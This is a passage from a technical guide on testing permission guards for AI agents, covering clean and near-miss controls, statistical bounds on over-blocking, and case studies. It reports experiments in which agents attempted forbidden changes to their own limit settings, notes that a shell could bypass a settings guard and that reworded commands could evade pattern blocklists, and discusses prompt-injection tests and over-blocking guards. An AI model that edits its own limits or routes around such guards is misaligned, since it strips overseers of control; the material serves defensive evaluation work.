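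Rewording the condition sometimes helps. The shop could define ownership as "if the order exists, it belongs to the customer", which a missing order satisfies. The age, amount and card conditions need the same wording, since a missing order has no age, price or card. Each condition can then fail alone, and the policy still permits the same refunds. But this separates the two rules in a test only if the code implements the new wording. If the ownership rule still denies missing orders, the test will pass even when the existence rule doesn't work.

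The tester can also call a rule directly, outside the guard, but this doesn't show that the guard uses the rule's result. Hayhurst and colleagues give an example in which one line of code sets A to "B or C" and the next sets E to "A and D". Three tests can satisfy MC/DC for each line separately without showing that C affects E, because D is false in the only test where C makes A true. Similarly, an age rule could return the correct result on every direct call while the guard never uses that result.

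### More than one ground for permission

Many policies permit an action on any of several grounds. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a guard for AI agents with policies in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Its policies contain three kinds of rule: *permits* (p), at least one of which must hold; *requirements* (r), which must all hold; and *forbids* (f), none of which may apply. The guard decides by the formula

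allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no evaluation error,

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Only the rules that apply to the proposed action enter the formula.

Suppose the shop now also accepts late returns if the manufacturer has recalled the product. Either a recent order or a recalled product is then grounds for a refund. The checks on ownership, amount and card become requirements, and the check for an earlier refund becomes a forbid rule.

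Each ground for permission needs its own control, in which the other ground does not hold. One control is a 12-day-old order for an ordinary product, and the other is a 45-day-old order for a recalled product. A 12-day-old order for a recalled product would not test the recall rule, because the guard would permit it even if that rule were broken. Masking can therefore affect permissions as well as denials. The guard must deny a 45-day-old order for an ordinary product, because neither ground holds.

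The remaining four cases each break a requirement or trigger the forbid. Writing them by copying the control with the recent order and changing one fact can miss a serious fault. Suppose a misplaced bracket makes the guard permit a refund if the order is recent and everything else is in order, *or* if the product has been recalled. The guard would then permit a refund for a recalled product to anyone who asked, on any card. It would still decide all seven proposals correctly, because the only one with a recalled product is a legitimate refund. Those seven proposals satisfy even the strict form of MC/DC.

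The tester can catch the fault without adding a case by copying a 12-day-old order for a recalled product instead. Both grounds then hold in the last four cases, so only the broken requirement or the forbid rule can justify a denial. The faulty guard permits all four cases when it should deny them.

Under the same two assumptions as before, the guard's decisions on these seven proposals determine its decisions on all 64 combinations of the six conditions. Any refund the guard should permit meets every condition that one of the two controls meets, so the guard permits it. Any other refund lacks both grounds, breaks a requirement or has an earlier refund. That makes it at least as bad as one of the five violating cases, so the guard denies it.

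The last part of the formula needs its own test cases. Sankar and colleagues distinguish a check that comes out false from one that the guard cannot carry out, and their guard fails closed if an applicable check cannot run. Otherwise, a shop that lost access to its refund history might treat the missing data as proof that no earlier refund exists. The tester should make each data source unavailable in turn and expect a denial. For example, if the recall rule applies to an order and the guard cannot read the product's recall status, the policy requires it to deny the refund even if the order is recent, although this is over-cautious.

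Sankar and colleagues also proved that their evaluator allows an action exactly when the formal policy does. The proof rules out a deny-all evaluator as well as a permissive one, unless the policy itself denies everything. But people still have to write the formal policy. A language model helped to draft three of the team's policies, for retail, airline and telecom agents, and the team corrected them by hand. These policies contain 45 rules for 43 tools. The proofs do not catch errors or omissions made in writing the formal policy, so even a proved guard needs test cases that come from the original policy.

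### Rules in order, and denials for the wrong reason

Some guards check their rules in order. In the design by Reddy and colleagues, the first gate that rejects a command ends the check and returns its reason. If a refund breaks conditions 2 and 4, rule 4 never runs. In a single-condition suite, case 4 satisfies rules 1 to 3, so the guard reaches rule 4 and the result depends on it. The order of the rules doesn't matter as long as they can only deny.

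It matters whether a rule can also permit. According to Kuhn, access policies normally consist of rules of the form "if [conditions] then [decision]". Suppose the guard obeys the first rule that matches, and the top rule permits all refunds under $10. The guard then never checks small refunds against the rules below it. The usual suite, built on an $80 order, would pass, but the guard would send $8 to anybody's card. To find this fault, the tester also needs single-condition cases for small refunds.

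A denial may also come from the wrong rule. Suppose the shop moves orders to an archive after 30 days, and the ownership rule cannot find archived orders. In case 2, the ownership rule then denies the refund whether or not the age rule works. The tester changed only the age of the order, but that change broke two conditions. The clean control cannot reveal the mistake because its order is recent.

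The reason that the guard returns can show which rule denied the request. The tester should require case 2 to end in a denial that names the age rule. A LeanGuard denial lists the identifiers of all the rules that failed, so the tester can require the age rule to be the only one listed. Reddy and colleagues' guard returns only the first reason. If that reason is the age rule, the case has shown that the rule denies on its own, even if a later rule would also have denied the refund.

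Proposals with a missing field or an invalid value need separate treatment, because the guard may reject them before it checks any condition. *Beyond Policy Engines* (2026), which describes a mechanism for admitting actions, separates its test inputs into valid proposals that the mechanism should accept, valid proposals that it should reject, malformed proposals and unsupported ones. Only a valid proposal that the guard should reject can count as evidence for one of the five refund rules.

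The reason a guard returns can be wrong. *Bounded Loops* reports that for 84 of its 233 mutants, a gate had reached a diagnosis but reported that it could not reach one. If the guard gives no reason, or an unreliable one, the tester can remove the rule being tested and check that the guard now allows the case.

### Testing combinations without assuming monotonicity

Some access policies have too many attributes for a tester to try every combination, and their implementations may be too complicated for the tester to assume monotonicity. *Pseudo-exhaustive Verification of Rule Based Systems*, by Kuhn, Yaga and colleagues, points out that a simple expression in a rule may correspond to thousands of lines of code.

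*Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing of Attribute Based Access Control Rules* (Kuhn, Hu and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for this problem, developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Texas at Arlington. Attribute-based access control grants or denies a request according to facts such as a person's role or the type of file. A poster on the method, *Rule Based Systems and the Intersection of Formal Methods and Testing*, calls the usual practice of testing important or common situations ad hoc and often not very thorough. The method works out which attributes each decision depends on, divides the problem accordingly, and then tests the parts exhaustively.

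One method rewrites the rules as a list of alternative grounds for access, each a combination of at most k attribute values, a form called *k-DNF*. A program then uses *covering arrays*, which are lists of tests that together contain every possible setting of any k attributes, to generate two sets of tests. The guard should grant access in every test in one set and deny it in every test in the other. Any exception is an error, so nobody has to work out the correct answer for each test. A guard that denies everything fails every test in the set of grants.

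A tester can use far fewer tests when each ground involves few attributes. Fifty yes-or-no attributes have about 10¹⁵ combinations. But if no ground involves more than three of them, the tests only need to include every setting of every three attributes that is compatible with a denial. Each test sets all 50 attributes, so it covers 19,600 groups of three. If a faulty rule grants access on the wrong three values, at least one test that should be denied will contain those values, and the guard will grant it. Finding this fault does not require assuming monotonicity, but the tests could miss a fault that depends on four or more attributes.

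The method doesn't reduce the number of tests for the original refund guard. The guard's single ground for permission involves all five conditions, so k is 5, and the denials must include all 31 combinations with at least one failure. The clean control brings the total to 32 tests. One of them is the late refund to another card, which the guard with `==` wrongly permits.

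## How many clean controls are needed, and which

One permitted clean control proves that a guard does not deny everything, and a second can expose the exact-match guard, which permits only the order it has stored. It takes many varied controls to put an upper limit on the over-blocking rate, the share of legitimate refunds that the guard denies.

### The zero-failure bound

Let b be the over-blocking rate. If a tester draws k legitimate requests at random, the guard permits each with probability 1 − b, so it permits all of them with probability

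(1 − b)ᵏ.

When the guard has permitted all k controls, any over-blocking rate b that would make this outcome very unlikely is implausible. The usual convention is to exclude a rate "at 95% confidence" if the probability of permitting all k controls at that rate is at most 0.05. For b = 5%, this probability is 0.051 with 58 controls and 0.048 with 59, so excluding a 5% rate takes 59 controls, all permitted. Excluding a 1% rate takes 299.

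Solving for k gives the number of controls needed, and solving for b gives the highest rate that k permitted controls leave open:

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − b)

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the same formula and gives 2,995 trials for a rate of 0.1%.

| Controls, all permitted | Over-blocking rate still possible | Rule of three (3/k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
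| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The last column uses a shortcut called the *rule of three*, which puts the limit at roughly 3/k. It works because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small b, the logarithm of 1 − b is about −b. The shortcut is accurate enough above about 30 controls, but with one control it gives an impossible 300%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983, and drug researchers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends first asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the side effect. A guard tester should likewise check that the script would have recorded a denial.

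The ordinary margin of error for a percentage doesn't work here because, as *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) points out, it shrinks to zero when there are no failures. Ten permitted controls out of ten would then seem to prove that the guard never denies a clean control.

The 5% bound is only an upper limit, so a guard that has permitted all 59 controls may have an over-blocking rate of 4% or of zero. Requiring no denials is also strict, because a guard that denies only 1% of legitimate requests has just a 55% chance of permitting all 59. A tester who accepts one denial can still exclude a rate of 5%, but needs 93 controls.

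### When another control adds nothing

The formula assumes that the controls are independent draws from the requests the guard will face. Submitting the same $80 refund 299 times to a guard made of database lookups violates this assumption. If nothing else changes, the guard must give the same answer each time, so the 299 decisions provide no more information than one. Changing the customer's name or the order number adds little if no rule depends on it. A language model acting as a guard may answer the same request differently on different runs, so repeating a request measures how stable the answer to it is, but not how the model treats other requests.

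In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 96 test conditions for agent guards by varying 24 base cases, and they counted the base cases as the independent units. If a guard permitted all of 96 independent controls, the bound would be 3.1%, compared with 11.7% for 24.

Over-blocking can also be concentrated in one type of action, as with the baggage gate that Reddy and colleagues built. A sample of mostly cancellations could have shown a low average rate of over-blocking, so each type of action needs its own 59 controls. Five separate bounds, each at 95% confidence, give less than 95% confidence that all five hold, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns for checks on different fields of a document. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the bounds. Allowing 1% for each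 of five types of action requires 90 controls per type, or 450 in all.

### The same formula for violating cases

The formula also applies to violating cases if b is the *miss rate*, the share of forbidden proposals that the guard permits. A guard that denies all 20 violating cases in a test may still miss almost 14% of the population the tester sampled.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this to a rule that lets an agent perform a type of action unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten successes leave open a failure rate of up to 25.9%. Even at 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions would produce five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one.

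The tester chose each of the five violating refunds to break a particular condition. They are therefore not a random sample, and this formula, which would give a miss rate of up to 45%, does not apply to them. Conclusions from them depend on monotonicity and on the assumption that only the conditions count. The statistical bound is for guards where those assumptions are doubtful, such as a language model that scores a whole proposal.

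It is not feasible to test such guards on rare kinds of harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared eight public test suites with the sample sizes that sample-size formulas require, and found them adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Clean controls are usually easier to collect, since a working shop receives legitimate refund requests every day.

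### A score of zero for denying everything

A single accuracy figure can make a deny-all guard look good: on a suite of 95 violating cases and 5 clean controls, it scores 95%. *Youden's J*, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, avoids this problem:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A guard's *sensitivity* is the share of violating cases it denies, and its *specificity* is the share of clean controls it permits. J uses a separate share for each group, so the proportion of violating cases in the suite does not affect it.

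| Guard | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Accuracy on the 95/5 suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Deny-all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Allow-all | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| Decides by coin toss (on average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Misses one violating case in five | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 81% |

The deny-all guard has higher accuracy than the guard in the last row, which stops most forbidden refunds and allows every legitimate one. On J, the deny-all guard scores the same as a coin toss.

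*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind. It compares two judges (classifiers that label a model's responses) on 1,000 responses, 83 of which violated a policy. The first judge missed 20 violations and the second missed 36. The second still had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms and most of the responses were harmless. The first judge had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49.

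*StepShield* (2026), which evaluates detectors of rogue behaviour by agents, gives a more extreme example. A detector that searches for fixed patterns caught 86% of the rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.08. A language model used as a judge caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones, for a J of 0.90.

Youden's J gives both error rates equal weight, although a bank may consider one missed fraud worse than a hundred delayed payments. If they make no other errors, a guard that misses a fifth of violations has the same J as one that blocks a fifth of legitimate requests. Joint scores in agent benchmarks also combine different failures, so a test record should report sensitivity and specificity separately, each with its number of cases.

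### When forbidden requests are rare

Most customers who ask for a refund are honest, so a guard with a low over-blocking rate can still deny more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and its guard denies all 100 but has an over-blocking rate of 1%. The guard also denies 999 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, so about ten in eleven denials are wrong, even though its J is 0.99.

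In general, if π is the share of requests that are forbidden, s the sensitivity and b the over-blocking rate, the share of denials that are correct is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)b).

This share is called *precision*. People tend to ignore π when they judge such results, a mistake known as the *base-rate fallacy*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a higher rate, Axelsson expected the person in charge would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

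Detectors of hijacked AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that also included harmless sessions, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. They calculated that if only 2% of sessions were hijacked, one of their own detectors would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. These detectors examine finished sessions and alert an analyst, so a false alert wastes the analyst's time, whereas a false denial by a guard stops somebody's legitimate action.

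The example also helps decide how many controls a shop needs. If the shop wants at most one false denial for each correct one, and 0.1% of requests are forbidden, its over-blocking rate cannot exceed about 0.1%. Showing this takes 2,995 permitted controls. A shop can accept a higher rate and run a smaller test if a denied customer only has to wait for a quick staff check.

### Near-miss controls

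A guard may permit thousands of ordinary requests and still deny legitimate ones that resemble forbidden ones. A *near-miss control* tests for this. It is a legitimate request that differs from a violating one in a single fact. For the refund guard, the near miss of a 31-day-old order is a 30-day-old order, which the guard must permit. For a guard that reads free text, the two requests should share a topic and most of their wording. For example, a request for help analysing a malicious program after an attack could be the control for a request to adapt the same program to attack a company.

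Kaur's analysis explains why a few such controls can be worth thousands of ordinary ones. Kaur wrote it for tests that try to provoke harmful output, but the mathematics also works for controls. Let q₁ be the probability that a faulty guard denies the control, and q₀ the probability that a good guard does. When the guard permits the control, the odds that it is faulty change by the factor

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

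Suppose a guard that denies too much would deny a control with probability q₁ = 0.9, and a good guard would deny it with probability q₀ = 0.1. If the guard being tested permits the control, the odds that it denies too much are divided by nine. For an everyday request, q₁ and q₀ might be 0.1% and 0.05%, and the same change would take about 4,400 permitted controls. A control provides no evidence if q₁ and q₀ are equal, however often the guard denies it. This happens when the request is so ambiguous that a good guard might well deny it too, so the tester must make sure that a near miss clearly meets every condition for being permitted.

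Ahad and colleagues used near misses to study guards that treat an agent's action as suspicious if it depends heavily on text that a tool returned, since attackers can plant instructions there. In one example, a user asks the agent to send money to Alice. The user supplies her account number in one version, and the agent looks it up with a banking tool in another, but the transfer is identical. In a third version, the money goes to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned.

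Moving the required detail from the user's message to the tool's result made the action look more like an attack in all 24 base cases. On average, this harmless change moved the suspicion score further than switching to an unauthorised action. One complete guard, AttriGuard, blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. That gives a J of −0.11, although the margin of error for the difference includes zero. This was partly because an early stage let 57.5% of unauthorised runs skip the later security check, compared with 29.2% of authorised runs. If the test had left out the authorised versions, the 36.3% would have looked like modest protection.

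### Activation probes on same-topic requests

A good result on one set of harmless requests may not carry over to another. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested this with *activation probes*, small classifiers that compute a risk score from a language model's internal values while it processes a request. A guard can block every request whose score exceeds a threshold.

Schwarz built one probe for each of five models from 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary harmless ones. Schwarz chose each threshold using a separate set of harmful requests, so that the probe would catch about 95% of them, then ran the probes without further adjustment on two sets of harmless requests. One was XSTest, a public benchmark of 250 harmless prompts meant to challenge safety filters. The other was the legitimate requests from 70 matched pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the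 same topic and in a similar form.

| Model | Harmful requests blocked (of 70) | Harmless same-topic requests blocked (of 70) | XSTest requests blocked (of 250) | J on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 | 0.26 |

Three of the five probes behaved almost exactly like a deny-all guard on the matched pairs, but XSTest did not reveal this. For a probe that blocked none of the 250 XSTest prompts, the 95% interval for the over-blocking rate is 0 to 1.5%. That interval is correct, but only for requests like those in XSTest, and more prompts of the same kind would only have narrowed it.

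The probes scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. But a legitimate request on one topic often scored higher than a harmful request on another, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the error rates for blocking harmless requests and missing harmful ones still averaged 23% to 33%. Three other kinds of classifier, built from the same original requests, blocked at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

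Vocabulary probably explains part of the gap. Classifiers that used only a request's words or letter sequences also separated the original harmful and harmless sets almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on the matched pairs.

The result shows that a security analyst's everyday questions could get a very different response from the one XSTest results suggest. It doesn't mean that a deployed probe would block 69 of every 70 legitimate requests, because the pairs aren't a sample of real traffic. Language models drafted them, and Schwarz alone reviewed them.

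### Real requests and held-out controls

Near misses are deliberately difficult, so their denial rate doesn't measure how often the guard over-blocks in daily use. Measuring that requires a random sample of real requests. In the study by Abbasi and colleagues, changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. A tester therefore needs both near misses and randomly sampled requests, and should report the results separately.

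The tester should draw the random sample from all incoming refund requests, including denied ones, and have staff decide which are legitimate under the written policy without seeing what the guard decided. If the tester sampled only refunds the shop has already paid, and the current guard approved those refunds, the sample would leave out the customers the guard wrongly turned away and make the guard look better than it is.

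Some controls must also stay hidden from the guard's developers. Once a developer has adjusted a rule or threshold to let a control through, that control no longer shows how the guard treats new requests. Schwarz likewise warns that choosing a threshold based on errors in the final test fits the guard to that test.

Fresh controls do not fully solve the problem if the tester keeps testing until the result is good. A guard that denies 5% of legitimate requests has only a 4.8% chance of permitting all of the next 59. But if the tester restarts the count after every denial, the guard will eventually permit 59 in a row, after about 390 controls on average. The tester should set the number of controls before the test and report every denial.

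## Controlled tests of guards that include control cases

### One forbidden link and three controls

Ge and colleagues built control cases into the scoring rules of Doc2Harness, the benchmark in which language models write the software around a coding agent. A script replaces the agent's model and sends fixed commands, so differences in the results come from the software. The tester looks for effects in the requests the software sends to the model, the files on disk, the exit code and the printed output.

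The link test described earlier passes if the content of a file outside the permitted folder never reaches the model. Ge and colleagues identify three ways this can happen even though nothing blocked the read, and have a type of control for each.

| Control | What the tester does | Required result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | reads an ordinary file with the same tool | the content reaches the model | the software never passes file content to the model |
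| Same form | opens the forbidden link with a shell command, which the restriction does not cover | the outside file is readable | the read would have failed even without the restriction |
| Reverse | reads a link that points inside the folder | the content reaches the model | the software refuses every link |

The channel and reverse controls are both clean controls, because each tests a read that the software should permit. The reverse control is also a near miss, because it differs from the forbidden read only in where the link points. Software that reads ordinary files but refuses all links would pass the channel control and fail the reverse control. The link test uses only the reverse and same-form controls, because if the content of the inside link reaches the model, the channel must be working.

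If a control fails, every test that depends on it counts as a failure. Of the 130 test cases with controls, 114 depend on one, 15 on two and one on three. The most widely shared control, which confirms that an outside link is readable, covers six tests. Controls earn no points, so a submission can't raise its score by reading ordinary files.

The rule is sometimes too harsh. Suppose a submission's read tool correctly blocks the outside link, but its shell tool is broken. The same-form control fails, and the submission loses a point it deserved. The same happens to a submission that is stricter than required and also stops shell commands from reading outside files. Ge and colleagues treat any pass with a failed control as vacuous, which is wrong in these two cases. This may be acceptable in a benchmark, but a developer repairing a guard should check which control failed before changing anything.

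Nineteen models each built the software three times. The best model passed 53% of the tests on average, and the models averaged 44% on the permission tests. The main results don't separate the passes that the controls overturned, so they don't show how common vacuous passes were. The 328 tests are also not independent, because Ge and colleagues derived some from others by changing one detail, and a single defect can cause several to fail.

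### A gate that admitted nothing

A whole experiment, like a single test, can be vacuous if the guard denies everything. *BeTaL-GBI* describes a gate that decides whether a language model's proposals may change health records. In the first version of the experiment, the gate admitted none of the 768 outputs from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It could not parse 369, and the other 399 did not fit the required format.

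No harmful proposal got through, but the gate never reached the step of comparing a proposal with the evidence for it. The experiment therefore showed that the gate fails closed on malformed input but could not show *selectivity*, the ability to refuse bad proposals while admitting good ones.

The next version splits the result into two rates:

admission rate = outputs admitted / all outputs

task success rate = correct outputs / outputs admitted

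When no outputs are admitted, the second rate is 0/0. The revised scoring marks this rate as undefined whenever the admission rate is below 5%, because a zero would look like a measured failure.

In a later step, a program repaired only the syntax of simulated outputs with the same faults, for example by adding missing quotation marks. The admission rate rose from 0% to 46%, but the share of tasks completed correctly stayed at zero. Admitting some proposals is therefore not enough to show that a gate is selective. The proposals it admits must deserve admission, so a clean control needs a correct answer that the tester knows in advance.

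### Clean records and borderline records

The researchers tested the second version of the gate on 512 synthetic tasks. They planted severe contradictions in 116 records, such as an ambiguous patient identity, an expired entry or missing evidence, and deliberately left 99 records clean. The gate caught all 116 contradictions and refused none of the 99 clean records. In its ASSERT report, Microsoft also scores permissible and impermissible behaviour separately.

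The result for clean records depends on which records count as clean. The gate refused none of the 99 records in the group that the researchers had defined in advance, but under a broader definition it wrongly refused 5 of 117, or 4.3%. The target was at most 4%, so the gate missed it by one record under the broader definition. If the 117 include the original 99, all five refusals were among the 18 added records, and the gate refused more than a quarter of those. *BeTaL-GBI* reports both figures. Reporting only the first would have left out the records where the gate over-blocks.

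The guard permitted all 99 controls, so by the zero-failure formula its over-blocking rate could still be as high as 3.0%. This bound applies only to records like those in the test, which the researchers generated themselves, and not to a hospital's records.

The gate also has a strictness setting. A rule fixed in advance set it to 0.6, the highest value that met both targets. The gate met both targets at every setting from 0 to 0.6 and caught all 116 contradictions even at 0, so the extra strictness caught nothing more in this test. It also moved the gate closer to 0.7, where the gate refused 18% of the clean records. Because 0.6 was chosen using the results on these records, those results are not an independent check of that choice.

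### Probes, weakened policies and spreading refusals

The researchers probed the 16 gates of the second version's policy and checked that it admitted the clean case, called a *clean witness*. They also ran the probes on two deliberately weakened policies. One lacked two of the gates and wrongly admitted a proposal based on unsigned medical terminology. The other lacked the checks for ambiguous and unresolvable identities and failed the probes for those checks. The probes could therefore detect at least these missing rules.

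Another control tested whether the gate used the reference answers. The researchers shuffled the 512 answers at random, and all 512 of the gate's decisions stayed the same. This rules out a guard that gets a perfect score by looking up the answers. An exact-match guard passes in a similar way, by storing the clean control.

Two simulated attackers sent correctly formatted proposals. One always requested admission with high confidence, and 221 of its requests exceeded what the evidence allowed. The gate admitted 98 of this attacker's requests, none of them improperly according to *BeTaL-GBI*. The other attacker cited evidence that did not exist, and the gate refused all 512 of its proposals, as a deny-all gate would have.

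A gate can also judge every record correctly and still block everything, if each refusal spreads to other work. The researchers started with 112 pieces of work that deserved admission and varied how far a refusal extended:

| What a refusal stops | Legitimate work that continues |
|---|---|
| only the refused record | 112 of 112 |
| also work that depends on a shared terminology file with a missing signature or version | 84 of 112 |
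| all work of the same general type | 0 of 112 |

To reveal the problem in the last row, the tester has to submit a violating case first and then check that the guard still permits an unrelated clean control. A clean control submitted alone would not reveal it, because there would be no earlier refusal that could spread to the control.

The third version contains a near-complete example of a single-condition suite. It tests the check on an *attestation quote*, a computer's signed statement of what software it is running. The check accepted one valid quote and denied seven faulty ones, including an expired quote, one with an invalid signature and one that had already been used. Each denial came from the part of the check meant to catch that fault, not from a catch-all refusal.

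The system's developers produced all these results using synthetic data. No language model ran in the second and third versions, and the simulated attackers followed fixed programs that did not adapt to the gate. The results show that the software follows its declared policy on prepared cases, but not that the policy is medically sound or that the gate would be selective with a real model.

### Proving that a forbidden write was possible

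A zero-failure result is also uninformative if the forbidden effect could not have happened. Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, checked whether it could before they ran any model. They studied an agent that can edit its own settings. Some settings give the agent abilities, such as running tasks on a schedule. Six others set its limits, including which folders it may write to and who may send it messages. The guard, which they call a *floor*, refuses any change to five of these six settings. For the sixth, it refuses only the value that switches protection off.

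With the guard removed, a program wrote a new value to each protected setting in a scratch copy of the configuration file and read it back. Hossain and Mahmud would have excluded any setting the program could not change, because an agent that failed to change it would have seemed restrained. All six writes succeeded. However, the list of permitted senders is harder for an agent to change than the other settings because the agent must replace a larger block of settings, which makes attempts rarer with or without a guard.

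The main experiment used 18 requests. Six asked directly for a forbidden change. Six described a goal for which a forbidden change was the shortest route, such as reaching the agent from a laptop on the same wifi network. The other six asked for legitimate changes and served as clean controls. Each run began with a fresh agent, and the researchers read the outcome from the tool's input and the saved file because the agent's own account could be wrong. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger of the two main models. The last row is for the product as shipped, where the model can read in the tool descriptions which settings the guard protects.

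| Set-up | Runs inviting a forbidden change | Runs with an attempt | Runs with a forbidden change saved | Legitimate changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 72 | 25 | 25 | 21 of 36 |
| Guard | 72 | 26 | 0 | 22 of 35 |
| Guard as shipped | 71 | 25 | 0 | 20 of 32 |

The model attempted forbidden changes about as often with the guard as without it, so the zeros in the saved column are due to the guard. This model and a smaller one attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 guarded runs, and none was saved. The other 102 runs show how the models behaved, but they don't test whether the guard works because it had no forbidden change to refuse.

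In another test of the same software, six web pages contained hostile instructions. No harmful action took place in three runs on two models, but the models had not attempted any, so the gate had no decision to make. A report of "0 of 6 attacks succeeded" would have been the same without the gate.

### When clean controls fail without a guard

The stronger model made 22 of 35 legitimate changes with the guard and did no better without one, making 21 of 36. Without this comparison, the 37% failure rate with the guard would look like over-blocking. One of the six legitimate requests failed in all 24 tries because the model looked for a scheduling tool instead of changing the schedule setting.

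In the refund example, the tester submits each proposal directly to the guard, so a failed clean control points to a fault in the guard or the test script. When a language model has to produce the proposal first, the model can also cause the failure. The tester then needs to run the clean controls with and without the guard and compare the failure rates.

Such a comparison is imprecise with few runs. Even if the runs were independent, the margin of error for the difference between 22 of 35 and 21 of 36 would be about 23 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a guard that blocked one legitimate change in ten. This matters less for a guard that checks a fixed list of settings than for one that relies on a language model's judgment.

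Hossain and Mahmud also submitted 17 writes directly, without a model. The guard blocked five, and the eight that went through did not widen the agent's limits. A separate list of permitted settings blocked the other four. Those four are not evidence that the guard works, because they would have failed without it.

The guard covers only the tool for editing settings, so an agent with access to a shell could rewrite the configuration file directly. The experiment had only six wordings of each type of request, and the repeated runs of a wording are not independent. In every run, after the model's first call, a bug in the surrounding software placed the user's message after the actions the model had taken in response to it. Hossain and Mahmud warn that some counts may change when they repeat the experiment.

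### A pause that stops only one action

Some guards hold an action until a person approves it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the pause features of six open-source agent frameworks stop actions. One test program had a single step with two actions, one that waited for approval and one whose effect the program logged. In all five frameworks that offer approval before an action runs, the logged action ran during the pause, so rejecting the plan then would have been too late to prevent it.

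No language model took part in this test, so the failure came from the frameworks. When Khan connected live models to unmodified frameworks, forbidden effects occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan also built SoundGate, a separate gate that holds effects until someone decides on them, and the 1,200 runs are in effect its guard-off controls. With SoundGate in place, none of the measured violations occurred in any of the six frameworks, and legitimate effects still went through once approved.

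The release of approved effects matters because of how Khan defines a reliable stop. The definition has four clauses:

1. No effect under the gate's control runs between the pause and the decision.
2. A rejected effect never runs.
3. An effect runs at most once, even if the agent resumes its work after a pause.
4. Nothing runs after the user has seen that the agent was cancelled or timed out.

All four are safety properties, and Khan deliberately leaves out the liveness requirement that someone eventually decide on every held effect. So only the test with approved effects distinguishes SoundGate from a gate that holds everything forever.

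Khan also ran the gate on retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests. The agents finished their tasks, and the gate refused no legitimate change to the shop's data. But models ordinarily make such changes one at a time in these tasks, so the combination of actions that causes the leak does not occur. The tasks can therefore serve as clean controls but not as violating cases. A test on τ-bench alone would have found no leaks, and the frameworks would have looked safe even without SoundGate.

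The repair assumes that every external effect passes through the gate, which Khan calls *complete mediation*. SoundGate cannot hold an effect that takes another route.

### Violations written to match the rule

Clean controls do not help if the violating cases are too easy. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, tested several checks on coding agents and the files that configure them. The controls were 237 valid agent definitions, which a program converted without errors into the formats of seven coding tools. Madatha then injected three kinds of violation:

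- 10 files altered after the system had recorded their digital fingerprints
- 15 agent definitions that claimed tools above their permission level
- 20 commands and file paths that matched a list of forbidden patterns

The checks caught all 45. Madatha calls this *conformance testing*, which confirms that a mechanism does what its specification requires, and says that the numbers do not measure how well the checks work in the field. The caution is justified because Madatha wrote the 20 forbidden strings to match the list's patterns. An attacker could try a command that does the same damage but matches none of those patterns.

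Hossain and Mahmud measured how much the wording of a prohibition can matter, though they tested prohibitions in the agent's instructions rather than in a guard. One prohibition named the six protected settings, and another described the forbidden effects without naming any setting. The table gives the number of runs, out of 36, in which the stronger model saved a forbidden change.

| Instructions to the agent | Request names the change | Request describes only a goal |
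|---|---|---|
| No prohibition | 17 | 8 |
| Prohibition names the settings | 0 | 10 |
| Prohibition describes the effects | 19 | 0 |

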